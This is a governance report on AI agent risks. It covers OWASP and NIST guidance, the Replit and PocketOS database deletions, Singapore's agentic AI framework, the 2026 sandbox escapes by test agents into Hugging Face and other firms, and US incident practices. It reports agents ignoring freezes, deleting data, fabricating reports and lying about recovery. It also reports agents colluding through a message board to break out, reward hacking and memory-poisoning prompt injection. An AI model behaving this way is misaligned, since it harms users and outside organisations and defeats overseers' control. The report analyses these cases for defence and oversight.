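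Amazon could make most of the same legal argument against an agent that never made a mistake, and it has a commercial reason to want people to see its adverts. But the dispute also matters for safety, because a shop that can recognise an agent could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, which it would have no reason to do if it saw only an ordinary browser. The same information would also let the shop block a rival's agent or show it higher prices, so a rule requiring agents to identify themselves would probably need to limit how websites use that information.

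### OWASP's list and NIST's drafts

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used software security guidance, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The first risk on the list is goal hijacking, which includes prompt injection. Others include tool misuse, abuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. OWASP advises developers to treat all natural-language input as untrusted, give agents only the privileges they need and require human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends "least agency", which extends the principle of least privilege to autonomy, so an agent that only needs to compare kettles should not be able to buy one.

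*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's draft attack taxonomy (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to reduce the damage. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition already covered prompt injection and the security of agents, but NIST (2026) says the new draft focuses on attacks on agents. NIST published the draft on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December.

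A shared vocabulary would make published attack rates easier to compare. In the Gray Swan competition, for example, attackers could control part of one document or page (their capability) and knew the whole conversation so far (their knowledge). A developer who tested against an attacker with less knowledge could report a much lower rate for an equally vulnerable agent. Buyers can use the taxonomy's terms to ask what kind of attacker a developer tested against, but the taxonomy does not set a maximum attack rate.

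NIST's work on identity comes closer to a practical control. In early 2026, CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for information on how to secure agents. The law firm Pillsbury expects the initiative to cover security controls, identity, testing and ways for agents to work together. Another part of NIST published a concept paper on how organisations could use existing identity standards to authenticate agents and to define and enforce their permissions. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) continued this work in October as part of a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation.

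An agent that uses the customer's login can usually do anything the customer can, and the shop's records may not show whether the agent or the customer placed an order. An agent with its own credential could be restricted to ordering one kettle for up to $40. This would limit the damage from an attack and make the attack easier to investigate, but it would not prevent the attack, because the agent could still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

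None of these documents is binding. OWASP's list is voluntary, the taxonomy is a draft that defines terms, and the identity work has not produced a requirement. But Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what supervisors expect and buyers demand, especially in regulated industries such as finance. A bank may therefore have to explain how it controls its browser agents well before a company that sells such agents to shoppers does.

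## Business agents with write access: the Replit deletion and Singapore's framework

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but an agent that can change a company's data can cause a large loss without one. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The agent had *write access*, which is permission to add, change or delete data as well as read it.

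### What Replit's agent did

Replit's customers describe an app in ordinary language, and its agent writes, tests and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, spent nine days building an app this way. According to SaaStr's account, the app's database held records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin did not realise that the app used the same database for development and live data. The agent could write to that database.

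Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. Nothing in Replit's platform enforced these instructions. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data.

Lemkin says the agent then fabricated reports and user data. It also told him, falsely, that recovery was impossible because it had "destroyed all database versions". The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin ignored the agent, tried the rollback and got his data back.

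The agent later wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation when asked for one, and this one had already made several false statements about the same events.

The deletion was a harmful action, but the claim about recovery was bad advice, which a chatbot with no tools could also have given. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good. A company that restricts what an agent can do still needs a way to check what the agent reports, especially after something goes wrong.

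Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration, agent access to the documentation, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separation as a beta release. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database and the published app uses the production one. SaaStr thinks these changes would have prevented the deletion, but doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze.

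### The PocketOS deletion in April 2026

A similar deletion happened nine months later with a newer model. PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the agent deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*.

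SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent was working in a *staging environment*, a test copy of the company's system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives the point of view of Railway, the company that hosted the database, says the agent then found an access token on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion of a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the account, and the volume held live data. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

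Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and the loss of months of data. Railway says it has since recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back.

In both cases, an agent ignored a written prohibition and had credentials that let it do so. PocketOS had a separate test environment, the main safeguard that Lemkin's app lacked, but the test environment failed to protect production because the agent could reach a token that worked there too. How often this happens is unknown, since nobody has published the number of coding sessions that ended without a loss. But the two incidents show that a better model and a test environment are not enough if the agent can find a powerful credential.

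### Which controls would have worked

| Control | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test and production systems | Would have blocked the deletion | In place, but the token worked in both |
| Read-only access by default | Would have blocked the deletion | Would have blocked it if the rule covered the token |
| Preview that the platform enforces | Would have shown Lemkin the deletion first | Available on Railway, but the agent's route bypassed it |
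| Reversible deletion | Rollback restored the data | Missing from the route the agent used |
| Compensating action | Little use | Little use |
| Spending or step limit | Would not have helped | Would not have helped, because one call was enough |
| Logs outside the agent's control | Would have helped to expose the false reports | Would have helped to trace the call |

A preview only works if the agent cannot bypass it. Railway's dashboard holds proposed changes until the user presses a button to apply them. It also delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could change their minds. The API that the agent called had neither safeguard. Its designers had assumed that an engineer had thought about any command sent with a valid token. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

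Databases already let a program group changes into a *transaction*, which takes effect only when the program commits it and can be discarded until then. A company could run each of an agent's commands inside a transaction, count the affected records and discard the changes if there are too many. If a task should alter five records and the command would delete 1,206, ordinary software can stop it without understanding why the agent wrote it. Transactions would not have protected PocketOS, because its agent deleted the storage underneath the database.

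After a commit, the company needs a backup to undo the change, and restoring it can also erase valid data. Replit's rollback discards every change since the chosen checkpoint. If a shop takes 40 orders an hour and restores its database to a point six hours earlier, it loses 240 orders unless it has another record of them. A window for undoing changes helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. People notice a missing database within minutes, so a 48-hour window is long enough, but a wrong price in one record might go unnoticed until the end of the month.

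Some actions affect people outside the company's systems, and a rollback cannot undo those effects. The company can then try to repair them with a *compensating action*, such as a refund for a wrong payment. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports an Australian case in which an agent meant to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. The gym could put that person back, but only before the class took place.

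Spending and step limits suit losses that build up gradually. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives two examples. Cyber Sierra's agent for security questionnaires stops if an answer fails its checks three times. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, caps its payroll agent's monthly bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. This cap does not prevent payments to the wrong people, so Terminal 3 also limits which employee records the agent can use and blocks its access to their bank details.

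### Action-space, autonomy and the four levels

Singapore launched the framework in January 2026, and IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

IMDA uses two measures of what an agent can do, action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space depends on its tools and its permissions on those tools. An agent that can only run code in a sandbox has a small action-space, while one that can operate a whole computer can do almost anything a person could do on it. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a fixed procedure has less autonomy than one that chooses its own steps.

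These measures are part of an ordinary risk assessment of how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. More autonomy makes errors more likely, and a wider action-space makes them more serious. IMDA also includes the sensitivity of the data, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems and whether the organisation can reverse the agent's actions.

The framework has four levels of human involvement:

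| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as any payment, and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance, but may audit the work later |

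At every level, IMDA advises organisations to set checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. Its examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. If a company applied this literally to a customer service agent, someone would have to approve every email, so most companies will probably need a narrower rule for routine messages.

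IMDA prefers *structural controls*, which the surrounding software enforces, to *prompt-based controls*, which are instructions to the model. If an agent should not delete records, its database account should lack permission to delete them. Both coding agents did what their instructions prohibited. Instructions and model-based filters are still useful where no fixed rule can describe the danger. Harmful content, for example, takes too many forms for a list of banned words to catch.

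### The OpenClaw case study

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant controlled through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It started as a hobby project in November 2025 and spread quickly. By default, it can open any file that the user can, including files that hold passwords and access tokens. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026) counts more than 400 reported security vulnerabilities by late April, including over ten critical ones, and more than 800 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace in February.

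IMDA advises against using the open-source version of OpenClaw for critical systems or financial transactions. For other uses, it recommends running several agents with narrow roles instead of one with access to everything, and using a separate device or cloud machine without sensitive data. Low-risk tasks can run automatically, but high-stakes or irreversible ones need approval through the system's own controls. If a user asks OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", it should show a preview and wait for approval before deleting files. IMDA tells organisations to test that it does wait.

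Two of the recommendations go further than most advice on agents. The kill switch, the logs and the limits on outgoing connections should run on a separate system that the agent cannot change, so that it cannot turn off its own kill switch. The agent should also never hold real credentials. It sends requests with a placeholder, and an intermediary program swaps in a real, short-lived token with narrow permissions. With this arrangement, the PocketOS agent would not have found a usable token on the machine unless someone had left another one there.

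The case study also describes a slower kind of prompt injection. An attacker could plant an instruction in OpenClaw's long-term memory to gather financial data in one place, and later plant another to copy any collected data to an external backup. Each instruction seems reasonable on its own, but together they make the agent send the company's financial data to an outsider.

IMDA concedes that there is a trade-off. An assistant without access to email, files or a calendar is much safer but not very useful.

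### Grading three agents

Grading an agent takes some judgement because the framework doesn't produce a score. The table applies the framework to three agents that work with a company's customer database.

| Agent | Action-space | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions | Reads the database | Agent operates, human observes |
| Drafts refunds and corrections | Reads the database and writes to a queue of drafts | Agent proposes, human operates |
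| Carries out refunds and corrections | Changes live records and pays money | Agent operates, human approves |

An agent that only reads cannot damage a database, but it can reveal private information. The consultancy Knovel tested this risk at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. Testers logged in to seven accounts with different access rights and asked indirect questions about information those users should not see. For example, they logged in as a property user and asked about a hotel's revenue. A read-only agent should have only the access rights of the person asking. If it can also send emails or open web pages, it can leak data outside the company, and letting it run without approval becomes much harder to justify.

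Bank of Singapore uses an agent of the second kind. It reads customers' financial documents and drafts memos on where their wealth came from. Staff must check and approve the memos. The agent makes no decisions, but automation bias could lead staff to miss a mistake in a draft, so the grade is reliable only if they review the drafts well.

For an agent that executes changes, a single level is usually too crude. Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its IT support agent by severity, reversibility and whether human review is practical:

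- About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, run automatically, with an audit of a selection every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as repairs to connections between systems, need an engineer's approval.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases of new software, stay entirely with people.

This is a sensible system, but Dayos may be too generous in classing password resets as fully reversible. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back the next day but cannot take back any files the impostor has copied.

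By the framework's criteria, an agent that can only read data may need tighter controls than one that can take actions, for example if the first can read every patient's medical record and the second can reschedule meetings.

### Approval at scale

Human review is the weakest part of any framework that relies on approvals. IMDA states that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale", and that constant requests for approval lead to fatigue and automation bias.

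Tiers like Dayos's reduce the problem. If a company had 1,000 tickets a day and a proper review took five minutes, reviewing every ticket would take more than ten full-time engineers, while reviewing only the middle 30% would take about three. A large company could afford three, but each engineer would still face around 100 approvals a day, nearly all for correct proposals.

An agent can still save time when a person reviews its work. Cyber Sierra says its agent cut the work on a client's security questionnaires from over 100 hours to 15 minutes. If a questionnaire had 300 answers and a person spent two minutes checking each one, the total would be just over ten hours, about a tenth of the original time. It is less clear whether anyone can read 300 repetitive answers carefully.

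IMDA also recommends tracking reviewers' response times and rejection rates. Response times are useful at the extremes, since nobody can read a complicated database command in one second. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If the agent gets 1% of its proposals wrong, careful reviewers who see 300 proposals a day should reject about three. If rejections fall to zero, the agent may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Planting faulty proposals, as some testers of financial agents do, would show whether reviewers are still reading.

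Another option is to ask for approval less often. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session, while approval for a system command can be permanent within a project. Permanent approval means far fewer interruptions, but a later command can resemble an approved one and do something worse. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a command looks suspicious, so the protection partly depends on a detector that may miss things. Singapore's government technology agency lets some coding agents run certain commands inside a sandbox without approval. Where possible, this is probably better, because a mistake inside the sandbox does little harm even if nobody reviews it.

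An agent may call a service directly, as the PocketOS agent did, so the safest place to check deletions and payments is the service that carries them out. IMDA adds that organisations should refuse an action by default if the approver is unreachable, which for a database usually only delays the work.

### ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST SP 800-53

Most of these controls are older than AI agents. ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls and keep checking them, and an outside auditor can certify the result. Its reference list of controls includes separating development, test and production environments, restricting privileged access, keeping logs and making backups. Separating these environments for Lemkin's app would have prevented the deletion without any rule about AI.

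Certification gives less assurance about a particular agent. An organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the decision, and the certificate may not cover the department that runs the agent. An auditor might also find a good policy on access tokens but miss a token that a developer left on a laptop.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same kind of management system to AI. Organisations must assess the risks of their AI systems and the possible effects on people. The standard covers both systems that analyse and systems that act, and it leaves the organisation to decide what an agent may do. ISO/IEC 42001 can help a company decide whether an agent should issue refunds at all, and ISO/IEC 27001 can then help it restrict the agent's account.

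NIST SP 800-53 is a more detailed catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies must draw on and other organisations may use. It covers least privilege, separation of duties, control of changes, backups and the protection of logs from tampering. An *overlay* selects and adapts these controls for one kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for AI, including separate ones for single agents and systems of several agents. The controls need some adaptation for agents because access rules are usually designed for accounts that each belong to one person or one predictable program. IMDA notes that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions or creates further agents to help it. Its rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

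Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reported in October 2026 that ministers were considering tighter protection as systems become more autonomous. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* reported in November 2026 that Singapore was developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries.

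IMDA has also made the framework easier to check. In October, it released a starter kit for testing agents, which Chee says examines how an agent reached a result as well as whether the result was right. The kit covers the tools the agent used, the data it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. The gym-booking agent would have passed a test of the final result alone if its user got a place. IMDA also announced the first five companies accredited to test AI systems for others, so a customer could require an independent test in a contract without a new law.

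## The 2026 test incidents and the US practices for containing agents

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations. The companies had been testing how well their models could hack, and the models had reached real systems outside the tests. Unlike the customers of Replit and PocketOS, who had chosen to use the agents that deleted their data, these organisations had not chosen to use the agents involved.

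Developers run these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. In a typical capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off the filters that normally block hacking because they want to measure everything the model can do. With the filters off, the sandbox is the main protection for everyone outside the test.

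### How the models reached real systems

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software from an internal package service that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the test's answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for its messaging platform. OpenAI (2026) also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

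The agents were supposed to work separately, but they used the package service as a message board to share what they had found. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Most of the agents already had the right answer but thought the grader would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

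After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth, from January. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of anything to get online.

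| Claude model | Response to signs that the target was real | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Mythos 5 | Kept stating that the internet was simulated | Published a malicious package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
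| Internal research model | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped | Compromised one company's application |

The original three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. The true chance depends heavily on which exercises the trial includes, because four of the six runs came from a single exercise.

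In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that view in September, after researchers reran the models from points in the original transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the misconfiguration. It found no attempt to conceal anything. The research organisation METR is investigating independently.

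In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, and this time they were right, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would attack a real company.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta made similar disclosures. Google's Gemini broke into three companies, and a Meta model broke into one. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

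Johnson adds that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity, which suggests that few of its own escapes were this serious. But an automated search can miss things, as Anthropic's first one did, and other companies' tests may have gone worse.

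### Why the sandbox matters only if the system can act

The quality of a test's isolation matters to outsiders only if the system can act. If a developer forgets to disconnect the test computer from the internet, an agent may attack a company that has nothing to do with the test. A credit-scoring model tested on fictional applicants under the same conditions may produce terrible scores, but they stay in the test.

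Tests of analytical systems can raise other concerns. For example, a hospital that tests a diagnostic model on real patients has to protect their records and prevent doctors from acting on bad results.

Many rules for AI apply only once a company releases a product or someone starts to use it. An agent under test can hurt outsiders before then, and often has fewer safeguards than the released version. California already requires permits for testing driverless cars, because other people use the same roads. A hacking test is supposed to run in an isolated environment, so the risk to outsiders depends on whether that environment is actually isolated.

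### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI), the term that federal agencies have used for AI in general since an executive order in September.

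An *SI control incident* occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. The limits can be implicit, and the agencies include cases where an agent exploits a misconfiguration that a person introduced. Anthropic's incidents therefore appear to qualify, even though nobody had told the models which systems were off limits.

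A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. An example is a sandbox with an open internet connection that the agent never used. Recording near-misses helps developers fix such faults before anyone gets hurt.

The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, because an attacker directed them. If a hidden instruction makes a browser agent buy gift cards, they would class that as a cyberattack but not primarily as a control incident. The distinction is reasonable, because a company whose agent obeyed an attacker needs better defences against hostile text, while a company whose agent ignored a freeze on changes, as Replit's did, has a different problem. But investigators may need weeks to find out which happened, and they have to stop the agent in either case.

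The incident on OpenAI's message board is harder to classify. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. If the second agent counts as an attacker, the first was following instructions. The episode would still be a control incident because of what the second agent did, but a company that counted incidents agent by agent could get quite different totals.

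Control incidents can also occur outside computer networks. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and agents that manipulate "physical actuators", the motors and valves a machine uses to move things. A warehouse robot opening a locked gate without permission could count as a control incident, but a robot injuring someone while doing exactly what its operator had asked would not, because it had stayed within its limits. The definition therefore leaves many ordinary robot accidents to machinery rules.

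NSA (2026) describes control incidents in its announcement as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. The formal definition is wider and also covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company. This makes it better for prevention, since OpenAI's agents misused the company's internal systems for weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

### The ten practices, stage by stage

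| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public |

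Earlier interagency guidance on agents, which the law firm Reed Smith summarises, already recommended least privilege and separate test environments. The new practices also cover what to do when the separate environment fails. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the practices are aimed especially at models that are not yet on the market or have reduced safeguards.

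**Prepare.** Developers should apply least privilege and, where possible, limit the agent to a list of permitted network destinations. They should route any other necessary traffic through a gateway they monitor. A permitted list would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, because those exercises needed no internet access. It would have helped OpenAI less, because its agents escaped through a package service, the one service they were allowed to use. A monitored gateway might have caught them, since a package service has little reason to contact unrelated websites.

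The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, which the developer discards after a run. If each of OpenAI's runs had used its own package service, the agents could not have left messages there for each other. This costs more than sharing one service, but it removes that channel without anyone having to recognise a suspicious message.

Prompts should state the limits of the task. Anthropic now wants its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A model that has been told it has no internet access may conclude that the internet it finds is fake. In the reruns, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw signs that the attack was unauthorised. Mythos 5 responded far less to such signs, so a clear prompt is useful but cannot replace a sealed sandbox.

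Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks suggest that this check is a safety measure as well as good test design, because an agent that cannot solve a task as intended may keep looking for another way.

Developers should also decide in advance which events will trigger a shutdown, and automate the response. Stopping a test agent is easier than stopping a humanoid robot, which can fall over, so the monitor that triggers the shutdown can be very sensitive. If such a monitor had wrongly stopped 1% of the runs in Anthropic's first review, the company would have had to repeat about 1,400 runs. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

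Drills and severity criteria help staff use these mechanisms. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity that responders traced to the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another OpenAI team had seen agents using the board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. If OpenAI had required tests to stop after any unexpected internet access, on-call staff would not have had to decide whether to stop this one.

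**Detect.** Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to monitor an agent. METR's president told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on such systems, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. Anthropic's trials of new monitors on its own incidents support the agencies' caution. One monitor that read the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A simple alarm on network traffic doesn't depend on that reasoning, although a clever agent might still find a route that the alarm doesn't cover.

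**Respond.** Evidence has to be kept when an agent is shut down. Anthropic could find a January attack in August only because it still had the transcripts. Logs are also the only way to tell whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's instructions, a distinction the agencies' definition makes.

**Recover.** OpenAI's experience shows why the agencies want developers to verify containment before they restart an agent. In early July, the company removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, which also wiped the message board. It then resumed testing. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new board, and within days they had got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had closed the known holes, but nobody had established that the agents couldn't find others. According to Johnson, the guidance would involve executives in the decision to restart,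 after staff have told them the risks. That would make it harder for a team under pressure to treat a restart as routine.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. That was fairly quick, but the earliest attack dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time it published had noticed anything.

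### Help for the organisations that agents attack

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The law firm Allens (2026) warns that every organisation is at risk, especially one with information or access that could help an agent achieve its objective. The agents targeted Hugging Face, for example, as a possible source of the answers to a test.

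Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, which had been running with reduced safeguards. TechCentral.ie reports that Hugging Face could not use commercial US models to analyse the attack, since this meant feeding them large amounts of real attack code. It used open models instead to get around the commercial models' safeguards.

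The agencies' practices do include a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and one of the ten covers coordination with affected parties. The developer also has the best record of what its agent did, so a well-prepared developer can help the victim. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted cybersecurity users.

These practices are only a partial answer. They are voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on them, and a small company may not know which developer to contact. A legal duty to report, like the one for driverless-car crashes, would help more. It could start by requiring developers to notify the victim promptly and provide a copy of the relevant logs.

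### Should rules depend on what a model can do?

Some people would go further and regulate the most capable models before deployment. Their best argument is the summer's incidents, for which rules that begin at deployment would have come too late. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the Hugging Face case exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and developers' security. Zhang and Kodama (2025) recommend in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that China require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make leading developers maintain safety policies. They see EU and US state rules converging on such policies.

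Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes the same disagreement in India. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the testing company AiEnsured, wants a regulator that can demand tests, investigate incidents and delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary but set binding rules for companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and credit. He argues that India mostly deploys other countries' models, so a blanket law would burden start-ups that never train one. He would change his position if an Indian company began training frontier models.

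However, capability is an imperfect guide to danger. Anthropic's models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the older Opus 4.7 caused what the company at first considered the most serious harm. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly isolated sandbox. A capability threshold, like any rule based only on the model, would not account for the sandbox.

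A regulator can apply such a threshold only if it knows what a model can do, and developers find that out by running the kind of test that went wrong in 2026. A law that requires more of these tests without requiring containment could therefore cause more incidents.

Capability thresholds make most sense for deciding who must meet strict containment rules during training and testing. At that stage there may be no deployment to regulate, and only a few companies would have to comply. After release, an agent's tools and permissions are a better indicator of the harm it could do.

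### Bengio's proposal for AI without agency

In February 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that developers should build a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as an alternative to ever more capable agents. The system would have no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer.

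The 2026 incidents partly support the worry behind this proposal. OpenAI traced its agents' behaviour partly to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. Anthropic tested the link by training a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. If rewarding a model for completing tasks can teach it to do this, a model trained only to explain and predict might well be safer.

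One objection is that an analytical model becomes an agent once someone attaches tools to it. A short program could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to capture the flag, take that action, report the result to the model and ask again. The model would still only be answering questions, but the program and model together would be an agent. If breaking into Hugging Face were the action most likely to work, an accurate model would give that answer.

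This reply doesn't defeat the proposal, because a developer would have to build that loop deliberately, and the program could refuse any action that the model considered likely to cause harm. But developers could still build the loop, and many companies would have a strong incentive to do so because they want AI that completes work. Non-agentic design therefore cannot replace controls on tools and permissions.

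Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. This use is attractive because the system has no stake in finishing the task. However, its estimates would determine whether a dangerous action took place, so it would need the same kind of evidence as the camera network used to locate people around a factory robot.

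## One model under three EU regimes: loan scoring, web booking and a warehouse robot

EU law can treat one general-purpose model in three ways, depending on what companies build with it. A bank might use the model to score loan applicants, a travel company to run a browser agent that books flights and hotels, and a logistics company to steer a mobile robot that carries boxes around a warehouse. Only the bank's system is purely analytical, but it faces the most demanding requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

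The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for *high-risk* systems. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and most have no new duties. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations.

The AI Act does not mention agents. The European Commission's advice page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category because the existing definitions cover them. The Act defines an AI system as one whose outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments", which includes both a credit score and a robot's movements.

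### The two routes in Article 6

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can become high-risk under Article 6 of the Act.

Article 6(1) applies to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself. The product's law must also require an outside body to carry out a *conformity assessment*, which checks before sale whether the product meets legal requirements.

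Article 6(2) of the Act covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, border control and essential services.

Both routes depend on the system's *intended purpose*, not on whether the system acts. The intended purpose is the use that the system's provider describes in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name.

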